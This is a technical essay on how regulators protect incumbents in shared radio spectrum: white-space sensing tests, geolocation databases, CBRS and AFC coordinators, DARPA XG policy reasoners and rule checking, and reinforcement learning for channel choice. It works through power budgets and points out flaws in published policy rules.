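At nine field sites in Maryland and Washington, the devices correctly reported as occupied most of the channels on which viewers could receive a station, but three of them sometimes reported such a channel as free. The Philips device reported most channels as occupied wherever it was. At a football stadium and a Broadway theatre, it reported every test channel as occupied whether the microphones were on or off. The I2R device reported several channels as available while microphones were using them.

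A device that always reports "occupied" never misses an incumbent, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. False alarms don't harm the incumbent, but they defeat the radio's purpose by keeping it off free channels. Julius Knapp, who headed the FCC's engineering office, wrote in *Peer Review of Prototype TV White Space Device Phase II Study* (2008) that the prototypes' own emissions may have contributed to their false alarms.

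The laboratory also ran few trials, usually 30 at each signal level, as Bucher, Dillon and colleagues (2008) note in *Peer Review Panel Report*. By the same arithmetic as for DFS, a device that detected the signal in all 30 trials could still have a miss rate of nearly 10%. The reviewers, who were FCC engineers from other departments, would have liked 1,000 trials for every device. Knapp replied that Adaptrum's prototype took 185 seconds per scan, so 1,000 trials for a single data point would have taken more than 51 hours.

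### Why the FCC chose location over listening

Motorola's second-round prototype could also look up its location in a database of stations. With that feature on, it correctly reported every occupied channel at the field sites where it was inside a station's service area.

A database suits television because the towers do not move and the FCC already has records of them. It also works for the network behind one building, because a wall that blocks the tower's signal does not change the tower's coordinates.

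In November 2008 the FCC opened the white spaces to unlicensed radios. Its rules, in *Unlicensed Operation in the TV Broadcast Bands* (2009), required most of these radios to use a database and to sense signals down to −114 dBm. The FCC's *Unlicensed Operation in the TV Broadcast Bands* (2010) dropped the sensing requirement for radios that use a database.

The FCC gave separate reasons for television and for microphones. For television, sensing had never been decisive, since a radio that detected a station on a channel listed as free only had to notify its operator. This was because a receiver can pick up a station well outside the area where it is protected. For microphones, a sensor cannot distinguish licensed users from the far more numerous unlicensed ones, who have no right to protection. The FCC let licensed users register regular venues in the database and reserved two channels everywhere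 for those who move around.

Broadcasters objected. CommLawCenter wrote that the FCC had removed the "safety valve" in its original plan and now relied entirely on privately run databases. This is a fair point about redundancy, since a sensor and a database fail for different reasons and one can catch some of the other's errors. But the 2008 prototypes would have made a poor backup, because the ones that missed few signals also raised many false alarms.

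The FCC kept a separate approval route for portable radios that rely on sensing alone. Their manufacturers have to submit a working prototype for laboratory and field tests open to the public, and show an "extremely high degree of reliability" in avoiding interference. Under the 2008 rules, these radios could transmit at only 50 milliwatts, half the limit for portable radios that used a database. Manufacturers have little reason to accept the lower limit and extra tests when a radio that uses a database can get ordinary approval. CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rules still defined sensing-only devices in February 2026.

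### How a white-space database answers

A spectrum coordinator is a certified database or service that specifies which channels and power levels radios may use. The white-space version is the simplest. Under the 2008 rules, a fixed radio first registers its identity, its serial number, a contact person and its coordinates, accurate to within 50 metres. The database already holds each television station's location, power, antenna height and channel. It also holds cable companies' receiving sites and records of where and when registered microphones are in use.

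The database then works out each station's protected area and adds a separation distance. If the radio is outside the enlarged area, the channel goes on its list. The answer for each channel is essentially yes or no, because the rules set the maximum power for each type of radio in advance.

Each radio must check again at least once a day. If it misses a day, it may keep transmitting until 11:59 p.m. on the following day. A radio that checks just after midnight on Monday and then loses its connection can therefore continue until late on Wednesday, almost three days. The database had to copy the FCC's licensing records only once a week, so in the worst case a new station might wait about ten days for protection. DFS allows only ten seconds, but new television stations seldom start up at such short notice. The 2010 revision also requires portable radios to check their position every 60 seconds,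 since moving can invalidate their list.

The FCC can also use the database to stop a radio from transmitting. If a radio causes interference and nobody takes responsibility for it, the agency can have the database return "no channels available" the next time the radio checks.

Private companies run the databases. Before approving a company, the FCC had it open its system to a public trial of at least 45 days, in which broadcasters and others could enter locations and look for wrong answers. This kind of test is much easier to interpret than a sensing test because the same coordinates should always produce the same list, so an examiner can work out the right answer in advance. The trial cannot show whether people will enter true coordinates later.

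### Radios registered in empty fields

In March 2015 the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), which represents television and radio stations, asked the FCC to suspend the databases. NAB had found that more than a third of the fixed white-space radios were listed with wrong locations. Several were registered in the middle of empty fields or at one family's house, according to TV Technology's *NAB Petitions FCC to Shut Down White Space Database*. Next TV's *NAB to FCC* also reports fake serial numbers and false contact details.

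The weak point was a rule that let professional installers type in a radio's coordinates by hand. An NAB representative complained that "you can become a professional installer by installing it". NAB estimated that automatic positioning would add a few dollars to the cost of a device that sold for more than $1,000.

The Wireless Innovation Alliance, an industry group that supports white-space radio, replied that test entries are necessary for checking the system, as IP Carrier (2015) reports. Some of the records may well have been harmless. NAB had an interest in the outcome, and its figure counts wrong records, not viewers who lost their picture. Even so, an outsider could not tell a test entry from a real radio in the wrong place, and investigators can't use a record they can't trace to a radio.

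The FCC had foreseen false data in 2008, but mainly from people claiming protection, who might report microphones or receivers that did not exist. The FCC's *Amendment of Part 15 of the Commission's Rules* responded to NAB by proposing ways to prevent errors by the radios' owners. According to CommLawBlog, the proposals would end manual entry by professional installers and require fixed radios to register again after a move. The FCC adopted automatic positioning for fixed radios in 2019.

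A false location defeats the system even when no part malfunctions. The database returns the correct answer for the location it receives, and the radio transmits accordingly from somewhere else. Certifying both does not help, because the error is in the location passed between them.

The database's information about incumbents can also be wrong. NAB later reported errors in a database run by the British company Nominet and questioned Nominet's assurances that it had corrected them, according to TV Technology's *FCC Must Perform Comprehensive Review of TV White Space Database, Says NAB*. By the time the FCC rejected a challenge to Nominet's approval in 2022, RED Technologies had taken over Nominet's role.

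### Naval radars and coastal sensors at 3.5 GHz

Unlike towers, warships move, and the Navy does not publish their locations, so a plain database was unsuitable for the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), which shares the US band from 3.55 to 3.7 GHz with naval radars. Neenan (2026) describes three levels of priority in *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management*. The radars come first. Companies with priority licences must protect the radars from interference, and general users, who pay nothing for the spectrum, must protect both the radars and the licence holders.

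The coordinator here is called a Spectrum Access System (SAS). A base station registers its position, to within 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically, along with details of its antenna. It then requests a frequency range and a power level. Before granting the request, the SAS calculates how much interference the station would add at each protected site. For naval radars, it calculates in advance which base stations would have to stop transmitting if a ship used a given stretch of sea.

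This calculation adds up the signals from many base stations. No manufacturer could do that at the time of sale, but the SAS can, at least for the radios in its own records and in those of the other coordinators, which it exchanges data with every night.

Sensors along the coast detect the radars. Once a sensor reports one, the SAS has 300 seconds to confirm that the affected base stations have stopped transmitting or moved to another frequency. A base station must carry out an instruction within 60 seconds. A ship travelling at 30 knots covers less than five kilometres in those 300 seconds, but a radar that the crew switches on close to shore has no such margin of distance.

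In the industry's original protocol, each permission to transmit also lapsed after at most four minutes unless the SAS renewed it. If a base station loses its connection, it soon stops transmitting, even if no radar is nearby. Likewise, if a sensor fails, the coordinators treat its part of the coast as though a radar were present.

NTIA's laboratory in Boulder, which had tested the DFS prototypes a decade earlier, tested both the coordinators and the sensors. Software simulated base stations, sent prepared requests to the coordinators and compared their answers with those of a reference program. The FCC allowed limited commercial service in September 2019 and approved the first four coordinators for full service in January 2020. Testing in stages let engineers look for faults before hundreds of thousands of radios depended on the system. The developers of DFS later wished they had tested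 that way.

The sensors also restrict nearby base stations, because they need low interference to detect radar. A sensor has to recognise a radar at −89 dBm in one megahertz, so the coordinators keep the combined CBRS signal at the sensor below −109 dBm in each megahertz. An outdoor base station may radiate up to 37 dBm in each megahertz, so at full power its signal has to lose 146 dB before reaching the sensor. Over ten kilometres with a clear line of sight, it loses only about 124 dB. A base station at that distance would therefore have to cut its power by 22 dB, to less than a hundredth, even if it were the only one nearby and the sensor's antenna had no gain towards it. Because this limit protects the sensor, it applies even when no ship is near.

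### Setting a power limit at 6 GHz

At 6 GHz the main incumbents are microwave links, which carry data between fixed dishes for utilities, telephone companies and emergency services. Outdoor Wi-Fi access points that transmit at standard power must query an automated frequency coordination (AFC) system. The access point reports its location, how uncertain that location is, and the height of its antenna. The AFC system looks up the receiving dishes in the FCC's licensing records and returns a list of frequencies with the maximum power allowed on each.

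The limit at each dish is an interference-to-noise ratio of −6 dB, the same level as for the radars. Consider a microwave receiver whose electronics add 4 dB to the thermal noise, with an access point five kilometres away. In each megahertz:

receiver noise = −114 + 4 = −110 dBm

tolerable interference = −110 − 6 = −116 dBm

greatest power = −116 + path loss − gain of the dish towards the access point

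Over five kilometres of clear air, a 6 GHz signal loses about 122 dB. If the access point is well off to the side, where the dish has a gain of 0 dB, the calculation gives:

−116 + 122 − 0 = 6 dBm in each megahertz

Over a 20 MHz channel, that is about 19 dBm, or 80 milliwatts. If the access point stood in the dish's main beam, where the gain is 40 dB, it could use only 0.008 milliwatts, so the AFC system would in practice withhold the channel.

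Now suppose that buildings block the path and add 20 dB of loss. The calculation then gives 26 dBm per megahertz, which is above the general legal limit of 23 dBm, so the access point may use the full legal power of four watts. Changing one number in the path loss estimate has raised the permitted power fiftyfold. If the buildings are not there, the interference at the dish is far above the limit.

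Path loss therefore matters most in the calculation, and the FCC prescribes how to estimate it. Very close to the access point, the AFC system assumes that nothing blocks the signal. From there up to one kilometre, it uses a statistical model based on measurements in towns and suburbs, and beyond that a model that accounts for terrain. Unlike the SAS, the AFC system evaluates each access point separately and does not add up their signals.

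An access point has to check the database once a day, with the same grace period as a white-space radio. The FCC conditionally approved 13 AFC operators in November 2022, required laboratory tests and public trials, and approved the first seven for commercial service in February 2024. No sensors were necessary because the dishes don't move.

The airport's weather radar does not move either, so a coordinator could protect it from the hotel's access point without any pulse detection. At two kilometres the path loss is 113 dB, and the radar's noise is about −110 dBm in each megahertz. If the radar's dish adds 40 dB when it points at the hotel, keeping the interference 6 dB below the noise limits the access point to −116 + 113 − 40 = −43 dBm in each megahertz, or about a millionth of a watt over 20 MHz. The coordinator would therefore leave the channel off the access point's list, and the access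 point could learn without restriction on the remaining channels. The certifier would have to check that the access point can't transmit outside its list and that the location entered for it is correct, but not whether a neural network recognises the radar's pulses.

### Protection and wasted capacity

Supporters can point out that CBRS now works at a large scale. The trade publication Fierce Network reported in June 2026 that the largest coordinator, Federated Wireless, served 397,034 devices and had about 83% of the market. That implies about 480,000 devices share the band with naval radars. Hundreds of rural internet providers depend on the band, as do companies such as John Deere that run private networks.

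The number of devices shows that people can use the band, but it is weaker evidence than measurements of what reaches a radar. US government engineers have been collecting independent data. *NASCTN CBRS SEA High-Fidelity Data Products for ML-Based Signal Classification* (Sanders and Schumann, 2026) reports more than 20 sensor-years of recordings from the band and demonstrates a simple program that sorts the signals into broad categories.

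Critics say the protection takes up too much spectrum, and the government has partly agreed. In 2024 the FCC and NTIA revised the assumptions used to protect naval radars, which opened areas with about 72 million more people to uninterrupted use. The original margins had evidently been larger than the Navy needed. Google Cloud's *Areas with limited CBRS spectrum* still warned customers in 2025 that protection requirements might reduce the spectrum they could use in some places.

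In the television bands, the FCC (2023) took the cautious approach: it kept the established model for white-space databases and refused to allow more complex terrain-based ones. The simpler model uses an antenna's height above the average terrain, so it can count a valley as served even when a mountain blocks the signal. A radio in that valley then has to avoid a station that nobody there can watch. But every database can reproduce the calculation exactly, and broadcasters can check it. A more detailed model would recover some channels but give the parties more to argue about.

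A coordinator can also shut down. In June 2026 Google announced that it would close its SAS. Customers have until 10 June 2027 to move to another provider to keep their networks running, according to Google Cloud's *Spectrum Access System (SAS) retirement*. Fierce Network lists Federated Wireless, Nokia, RED Technologies, Sony and Keybridge as alternatives. Federated describes itself as the only provider whose sensors cover all US coasts, including Alaska, Hawaii and the territories. A customer can change provider within a year, but if the four-minute limit applied everywhere, an outage at a company with 83% of the market would stop most transmissions in the band within minutes.

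The rules are also in dispute. Large mobile operators would prefer exclusive licences at higher power. Neenan (2026) reports in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* that CBRS supporters fear disruption from higher power levels or an auction. The coordinators would still work at higher power, but other users would have to give way over a larger area around each base station.

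In January 2026 the FCC added another arrangement at 6 GHz, a class of outdoor devices called geofenced variable power devices, as NAPCO's *FCC Issues Fourth Report and Order* explains. These devices stay out of mapped zones around incumbents and adjust their power by location. CAICT's *United States* gives 27 April 2026 as the date the rule took effect.

### When the coordinator learns

Path loss determines how much power a radio may use, so a better estimate of it is worth money. Nguyen, Caromi and Kallas (2022) found in *Deep Learning for Path Loss Prediction* that a neural network could predict path loss at 3.5 GHz better than the Longley-Rice model, a standard method based on terrain. Federated Wireless has since put learned models into commercial use.

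In *AI and the New Economics of Shared Spectrum* (2026), Federated Wireless describes building three-dimensional maps of terrain and buildings from laser scans. Software then traces how radio waves bounce off surfaces and bend around corners. Base stations send back measurements of signal strength, data rates and interference, which machine learning uses to correct the model continuously. IEEE ComSoc's *Federated Wireless Spectrum AI* (2026) reports a claimed path-loss accuracy of 0.5 dB.

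Federated claims that this allows up to 20 dB more power at some sites and up to 50% more usable spectrum. Its chief executive, Iyad Tarazi, said that about a quarter of large operators' sites had been under some restriction and that the company had removed 99% of these restrictions, according to Fierce Network's *Federated Wireless launches Spectrum AI for shared spectrum*. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and they are mostly not about protecting the Navy. Tarazi was describing limits that protect operators from each other, and the 20 dB gain comes from coordinating priority licence holders. The white paper gives no results for interference at a radar.

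The certified part, the SAS, is itself a learner only if the learned model runs inside it. In IEEE ComSoc's account, the AI product exchanges data with the SAS and adjusts the requests that networks send to it. The SAS can still refuse a bad request, so a mistake in the learned model reduces the operator's performance but does not affect the radar. Federated's white paper, however, lists "continuous SAS decisioning at per-site granularity" as part of the system. By that description, the SAS has begun to use learning for assignments between licence holders. The evidence does not show that a learned model decides which base stations must stop transmitting to protect a ship's radar.

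If a SAS used a model that recalibrates itself from field data, its approval would mean less than it does now. The laboratory compared each SAS with a reference program on prepared cases, and such a model may give a different answer to the same case next month. Tarazi says of the models that "they keep learning and getting better". The model would still be far easier to retest than a learning radio. It runs in a data centre, and an examiner could rerun every case before each new version went into service, which no one could do with 480,000 radios that had each learned something different.

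A model that is accurate on average can still lead a coordinator to underestimate interference, because the coordinator looks for places where it can allow more power. Suppose ten sites have the same true path loss and the model's errors follow a bell curve. If the coordinator picks the site with the highest predicted loss, it tends to pick the one where the model overestimates loss the most. On average, the prediction for that site is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.5 dB, the overestimate is less than 1 dB and hardly matters. If it is 8 dB, perhaps in a kind of neighbourhood that was missing from the training data, the overestimate is about 12 dB, and the interference is about sixteen times what the coordinator predicted. Worst-case models waste capacity partly to guard against such errors.

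The model's corrections also come only from base stations, which report when they suffer interference. The model therefore improves where it has let operators disturb one another, but a naval radar sends it no such reports. If the model permits too much power towards the sea, the base stations' measurements may not reveal it. The hotel's access point has the same limitation. The government's coastal recordings could provide part of the missing check, since engineers could compare the power the model predicts at each sensor with the power the sensor measured.

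## Placing a fixed rule checker between the learner and the transmitter

A spectrum coordinator applies the rules in a data centre and sends each radio the result. In the 2000s DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried putting the rules inside the radio instead, in software separate from the software that chooses frequencies. Its Next Generation (XG) programme aimed to increase access to spectrum tenfold (Marshall, 2005, *XG Communications Program Information Briefing*). Military radios cross borders, and Marshall's slides show more than a dozen spectrum regulators from different countries. DARPA wanted a radio to work under a new country's rules as soon as an operator had loaded them.

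### Separating the choice from the permission

In most radios of the time, the rules were built into the firmware, so changing them required new software. BBN Technologies, a DARPA contractor, began by separating the rules from the firmware. *Next Generation (XG) Architecture and Protocol Development (XAP)* (Ramanathan and Partridge, 2005) describes a machine-readable format for rules and a program that checks proposed transmissions against them. An operator could change the rules by downloading a file or inserting a different memory card. Engineers in this field call such a rule a policy and the checking program a policy reasoner.

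SRI International, a research institute in California, then designed a new policy language and a new reasoner. *Policy-Based Cognitive Radios* (Wilkins, Denker and colleagues, 2006) describes the design. Sensors measure the signals around the radio. A strategy component uses the measurements to choose a frequency and a power, and puts them in a request along with a description of the radio and evidence such as sensor readings or a location. The policy reasoner checks the request against the active policies, then allows the transmission, rejects it, or returns further conditions that the request would have to meet. The radio may transmit only if the reasoner allows the request without further conditions.

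The strategy component can be a list of frequencies to try in turn or a neural network that retrains every night. Wilkins and colleagues propose certifying the policy reasoner once and each policy once, and testing each radio model only to see whether it acts correctly on the reasoner's replies. None of these approvals depends on how the strategy component makes its choices, so the manufacturer could rewrite the component, or let it learn, without a new certification.

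This argument has a gap, because in SRI's design the strategy component controls transmissions and has to wait for approval. An examiner might confirm that a hand-written program waits, but can't confirm it for a component that keeps changing. A learning radio therefore needs an enforcer, a separate part that has the only connection to the transmitter and blocks any frequency, bandwidth or power that the policy reasoner has not approved. The enforcer only compares a few numbers, so a laboratory can test it thoroughly. The certifier also has to make sure that no other software on the chip can reach the transmitter.

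With this arrangement, the hotel's access point could propose the weather radar's channel any number of times. A refused proposal would deliver no data and earn no reward, so the access point would gradually stop proposing that channel. Designs that build the interference limit into the learning algorithm rely on the learner to account for it, but here the limit holds even if the learner has no information about it.

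### One rule and three requests

SRI's language is called CoRaL, short for Cognitive Radio (Policy) Language. It is a restricted form of first-order logic, which combines statements about objects using "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". Each rule begins with "allow if" or "disallow if". SRI restricted the language because a reasoner might never reach an answer in a very expressive logic.

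A shared vocabulary defines terms such as centre frequency and received power, and policy authors can add their own. Denker, Elenius and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a Policy Engine for Spectrum Sharing*, report that they encoded major parts of the European DFS rules for 5 GHz. The hotel's access point would need a rule of that kind. A simplified version, for a channel centred on 5620 MHz, might read:

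```
allow transmission T if
    frequency(T) = 5620 MHz
    and power(T) is at most 20 dBm
    and there is a sensing record S such that
        S covers frequency(T) for all of the last 60 seconds
        and the strongest radar pulse in S is below -62 dBm
```

The policy reasoner would reply to three requests for this channel as follows:

| Requested transmission | Evidence supplied | Reply |
|---|---|---|
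| 5620 MHz, 20 dBm | 60-second record, strongest pulse −71 dBm | Allowed |
| 5620 MHz, 20 dBm | 60-second record, strongest pulse −48 dBm | Not allowed |
| 5620 MHz, 20 dBm | None | Allowed if the radio adds a 60-second record with every pulse below −62 dBm |

The last request is underspecified. A simple strategy component would try another frequency, while a more capable one would listen for a minute and resubmit the request with the record attached. The rule requires a record of 60 quiet seconds, not just the absence of any record of radar, because a radio with a broken detector would have no record of radar even if radar were present. Likewise, a radio that can't interpret a policy gets no approval under it, so it loses a chance to transmit but doesn't interfere.

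The policy reasoner stores nothing between requests. Wilkins and colleagues chose this design because a reasoner with memory could have an unlimited number of states, which might make it "nearly impossible" for authorities to verify. The strategy component therefore has to supply the 60 seconds of history.

### Speed and field trials

SRI's prototype handled about 200 requests per second. To test it, Denker and colleagues generated a request for every megahertz from 30 to 2500 MHz, or about 2,500 requests for each sweep of the sensor. One sweep therefore takes about 12 seconds to process, but a real radio would send requests for far fewer channels. DARPA required XG radios to abandon a frequency within half a second, which is enough time for about 100 requests.

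A Wi-Fi packet can be much shorter than 5 milliseconds, so an access point could not request approval for each packet. Each approval would have to cover a period of time, and with a longer period, the radio might keep transmitting for longer after a radar appears.

*An Application of Formal Methods to Cognitive Radios*, by Arkoudas, Chadha and Chiang of the telecommunications research company Telcordia, cites a much slower result. SRI's engine reportedly took 58 seconds to evaluate one request against only 11 policies, a figure from Deshpande's Virginia Tech thesis, *Policy Reasoning for Spectrum Agile Radios* (2010). The two measurements probably involve different tasks. In the demonstration that Denker and colleagues describe, the reasoner replied only yes or no, whereas the 58-second run returned a formula with 75 constraints that the radio could use to amend its request. A learner that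 simply tries another channel after a refusal could work with only a yes or no.

The main field demonstration took place in August 2006 at Fort A.P. Hill, an army base in Virginia. Shared Spectrum Company, another DARPA contractor, put six XG radios in vans and drove them past military radios in a clearing about two kilometres by three and a half. Engineers had placed the military receivers at the edge of their range, where one or two decibels of extra noise would cause errors. On the first drive, the XG radios stayed on fixed frequencies and disrupted the receivers. On the second drive, they could change frequency, and errors usually rose only slightly, if at all. More than a hundred officials watched, and some chose where the vans went next.

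The radios in the vans used a simpler policy reasoner from Shared Spectrum, with a less expressive language, while SRI's reasoner ran separately on recorded data, according to Denker and colleagues. The radios were also allowed to use only six frequencies, so the rules were easy to check. The demonstration was good evidence that a radio can sense other users and move out of their way in time, but it hardly tested whether a checker can contain a badly behaved strategy component, because none of the radios had one.

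The site did expose a weakness in sensing. Dips in the ground blocked so much signal that some radios could not detect others nearby, as with the network behind one building. The engineers had also stopped one radio in each military pair from transmitting, so a van could drive up to it without detecting a signal. They thought this made the test unrealistically hard because most military radios transmit as well as receive, but the condition is realistic for television sets, which only receive.

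*Experimental Field Test Results on Feasibility of Declarative Spectrum Management* (Perich, Foster and colleagues, 2008) describes further field tests of a complete system that restricted transmissions by place, time and detected signals. Microwave Journal's *Shared Spectrum Successfully Demonstrates Military Radios* reports another large trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, which Army and Marine Corps personnel attended.

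### Searching a rule set for gaps

Telcordia's version treats each request as a problem in logic. A policy has a condition for allowing transmissions, a condition for denying them, or both. The program joins three statements:

the request AND the allow condition AND NOT the deny condition

The rule checker uses a satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, including formulas that involve arithmetic. If such values exist, the radio may transmit, and the solver fills in any values the request left out.

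Suppose one policy allows transmissions between 5000 and 5700 MHz at less than 30 dBm before noon, and another denies anything above 25 dBm. A request to transmit at 5500 MHz at 10 a.m. that doesn't specify a power has solutions at any power up to 25 dBm, and the solver returns one of them.

The radio can also attach weights to the parameters it requests. In one of Telcordia's examples, a radio requests 8000 MHz, 35 dBm and 1 p.m., with weights of 10, 15 and 30. The policy allows either lower frequencies and less power in the afternoon, or the requested frequency and power early in the morning. The weight on time is greater than the other two combined, so the solver keeps the time and returns 5999 MHz at 30 dBm. A single proposal like this is much easier for a radio to use than a formula with 75 constraints.

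The same method finds conflicts between policies. If the solver finds no permissible transmission even when the request imposes no conditions, the policies together forbid everything. Deshpande's program, BRESAP, has more trouble with such conflicts because it turns every comparison into a true-or-false variable, so it needs extra rules to establish that a frequency can't be both below 10 and above 30. According to Arkoudas and colleagues, BRESAP can handle no more than 20 comparisons, while their own system handles many thousands. Their system answered requests against more than 50 complex policies in a fraction of a second on an ordinary laptop processor.

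For a certifier, the solver may be most useful before the radio goes on sale. A regulator could use it to search for any request that the rules allow on 5620 MHz even though a sensing record shows a radar pulse above −62 dBm. If the solver proves that none exists, the result covers every request a learner could make, a guarantee that no number of laboratory trials can provide.

The rule for the hotel's access point would fail this check. Suppose the access point has two antennas and each produces a 60-second record. One antenna is behind a lift shaft and detects nothing, while the other receives the radar at −48 dBm. The rule is satisfied because it requires only that "there is" a quiet record. It should require at least one complete record and also that every record be quiet. SRI's published listen-before-talk rule likewise requires at least one reading below the threshold, though its English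 version refers to the radio's peak sensed power.

An SMT solver is a large program and would be much harder to certify than a checker that only returns yes or no. A regulator could use the solver in an office to look for gaps in the rules, and the radio could carry a small checker that evaluates one fully specified request at a time.

In another Virginia Tech thesis, *A Complete & Practical Approach to Ensure the Legality of a Signal*, Cowhig (2006) uses tabu search to look for settings under which the radio's software would output an illegal signal. Tabu search moves step by step through possible settings and keeps a list of recent moves to avoid cycling back to the same settings. This is more efficient than random testing if illegal settings lie close together, but it can miss an isolated one.

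Cowhig acknowledges that the search does not give complete assurance and adds a self-test that runs while the radio is in use. One part of the test is in the program that chooses the settings, and the other is in the software interface to the radio, where an enforcer would be. The second part matters more for a learning radio because a fixed check at the interface also applies to later versions of the software. The search covers only the version that the laboratory had, and someone would have to repeat it after each round of learning.

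### What the checker takes on trust

A correct policy reasoner and a correct enforcer guarantee that every transmission satisfies the loaded rules, given the evidence in the request. Whether the radar is safe also depends on the evidence, the rules and the other radios in the area.

The policy reasoner's evidence comes from sensors that have all the difficulties of DFS. If the hotel's detector does not recognise the radar's pulses, it records no radar and the policy reasoner approves the transmission. The detector can also miss pulses by chance. In 60 seconds, a radar that turns once every 19 seconds sweeps past the hotel three times. A detector that catches half of the sweeps will miss all three in one case out of eight, and the policy reasoner will then wrongly permit the transmission even though its logic is correct. In *Probabilistic Reasoning for Dynamic Spectrum Access*, Martin notes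 continuing concern about whether radios can reliably determine the conditions on which compliance depends. The usual response is to set cautious limits in advance for all places, which can reduce performance even where there is no risk.

Since the policy reasoner has no memory, it also relies on the strategy component to pass on the sensor readings, which is risky if the strategy component learns. Suppose the access point can choose which of its two records to attach. It will get more approvals, and therefore more reward, when it attaches the one from behind the lift shaft. It can learn to do so by trial and reward, even if nobody programs it to deceive or sends false signals to the sensor.

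The remedy is to connect the detector directly to the checker and give the checker a timer for each channel, which restarts whenever the detector finds radar. The checker would no longer be stateless, but a few dozen timers need far less than the unlimited memory that worried SRI, and a laboratory could test them all. The certifier would then have to approve the detector as well as the checker, the rules and the enforcer, so the certified part is larger than SRI's argument suggests.

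The rules themselves can be wrong because someone has to translate them from legal language. For a conference in Dublin, the Irish regulator's permits allowed mobile use of certain channels "in Dublin city". Denker and colleagues encoded this as a circle with a radius of 15 kilometres, a reasonable shortcut for a demonstration. The regulator had not specified this circle, which covers about 700 square kilometres and extends well beyond the city.

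Two other examples from SRI appear to contain errors. Denker and colleagues describe a rule that allows transmission during a special event, but only if the radio is in a certain region. The printed code joins the two conditions with "or", so it would also allow transmission outside the region during the event, and inside the region on any other day. In the 2006 paper by Wilkins and colleagues, the English text gives a threshold of −80 dBm, but the code has "-80.0E-2", which normally means −0.8. If the unit is dBm, the radio could transmit over a signal about 80 million times stronger than the stated threshold. The rules that SRI actually ran may have been correct, but specialists wrote these published examples to show how clear the language is.

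A solver won't necessarily flag such mistakes, because a wrong rule can be consistent. It could help to have two teams translate the same regulation separately, then use the solver to look for a request on which their versions disagree. Shared Spectrum tried a more visual method. *Cognitive Radio Access Management for Public Safety Communications Systems* (Foster, McHenry and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator in which a policy writer drags a radio across a map, and a dot turns green where the radio may transmit and red where it may not. A policy writer who dragged the radio out of the permitted region would notice the mistaken "or" at once, but only if they thought to try it during the special event.

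Learning makes such gaps more serious. A radio with a fixed strategy might never submit a request that the rule wrongly allows, but a learner tries many requests and repeats the ones that earn a reward. A gap in the rule that protects the weather radar's quiet channel would give the hotel a lot of extra capacity. Harmless months before the learner finds the gap are weak evidence of what will happen afterwards.

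Finally, each checker handles only one radio's requests. Suppose the regulator expects ten access points near the radar and limits each to an interference-to-noise ratio of −16 dB. If there are a hundred, their combined interference is ten times the radar's limit, even though every policy reasoner has applied the rule correctly. A rule could lower the permitted power as the number of neighbours rises, but a radio can't count neighbours whose signals it doesn't receive. It would have to get the number from a coordinator such as the ones at 3.5 GHz. The six vans in Virginia were too few to test the combined interference from many radios.

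### What radio makers and standards bodies adopted

The software from XG did reach other radios, but often without the checker on board. Perich, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Dynamic Spectrum Access Implementation*, describe how Shared Spectrum adapted it to five military platforms:

| Platform | Where the policy reasoner ran |
|---|---|
| MAINGATE (DARPA) | On the radio |
| WNaN (DARPA) | On the radio |
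| EPLRS-XF (US Army) | In the network management tool |
| Thales JEM | On a separate computer |
| Harris Falcon III | On a separate computer |

Both platforms that carried the reasoner belonged to DARPA research programmes. The Thales and Harris radios were existing tactical models with too little computing power to run it, so a separate computer worked out which frequency ranges the policies allowed and an operator loaded the list. These radios still sensed and avoided other users, but the reasoner checked only the choice of frequency range, not the decision that a channel was clear.

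White-space databases and AFC systems also send radios a list of permitted frequencies worked out elsewhere, so civilian regulators arrived at much the same arrangement as the makers of small military radios. This arrangement suits incumbents that stay where they are, but a rule about the last 60 seconds needs a check inside the radio or a very fast connection. Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle now than it was in 2010, since evaluating one simple rule takes little of it.

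Other uses were at an earlier stage. Foster and colleagues designed their system for police, fire and ambulance services, with digitally signed policies that an incident commander could send to every radio at the scene. They called it a proof of concept that still needed live field demonstrations. There was also no agreed way to certify such radios. In 2010 the blog post *Testing and certification of Cognitive Radio equipment* reported that vendors had no standard test procedure. It suggested that a laboratory could test a single radio's sensing much as the FCC had tested the white-space prototypes, but that testing a network's combined interference would need larger trials like those of XG.

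The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) tried to give manufacturers a common design. Its standard 1900.5 set out architectures for controlling radios by policy and requirements for a policy language, but IEEE (2012) lists it as inactive since March 2022. The IEEE working group now describes the standard as "not so useful in guiding the development" of applications and is revising it. The group is also revising the companion language that IEEE published in 2020, because it was too limiting. The language was suited to checking a proposal that a radio had already made, but the group wants a policy engine to return a set of permissible options and narrow them down together with the radio's algorithms.

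That would make the checker more useful to the radio's designers but harder to certify. SRI's engine apparently slowed from milliseconds to nearly a minute when it had to report what it would accept. Closer cooperation also gives a learner more information about the limits, so it wastes fewer requests but can find any gap more easily. A plain refusal would be safer for the hotel's access point, and the learner would lose little time because it has only a couple of dozen channels to try.

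A companion standard, 1900.5.2, has had a steadier history, and IEEE approved a revision in December 2024. The standard defines models of how much spectrum each transmitter uses and how much interference each receiver can tolerate, so that software can calculate whether systems are compatible. These calculations could help assess combined interference, which a checker in a single radio can't do. The working group cautions that the models depend on good performance data and on model builders being willing to reveal how vulnerable a system is to interference.

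## Building interference limits into the learning algorithm

A rule checker can refuse a transmission, but it doesn't change the learner's goal. Researchers have also tried to build the interference limit into the learning algorithm, so that the radio learns to favor channels where it disturbs nobody. Such a radio would propose fewer transmissions that a checker refuses. It could also stay within a limit on total interference over many transmissions, which a checker without memory can't track.

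### How a radio learns to choose a channel

In reinforcement learning, a radio repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. For the hotel's access point, the state might be how busy each channel has been over the last minute and how much data the guests are waiting for. The action is choosing a channel for the next ten seconds, and the reward is the amount of data that gets through.

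The radio keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow each action in each state, and it corrects this estimate after every action. One common rule, called SARSA, is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

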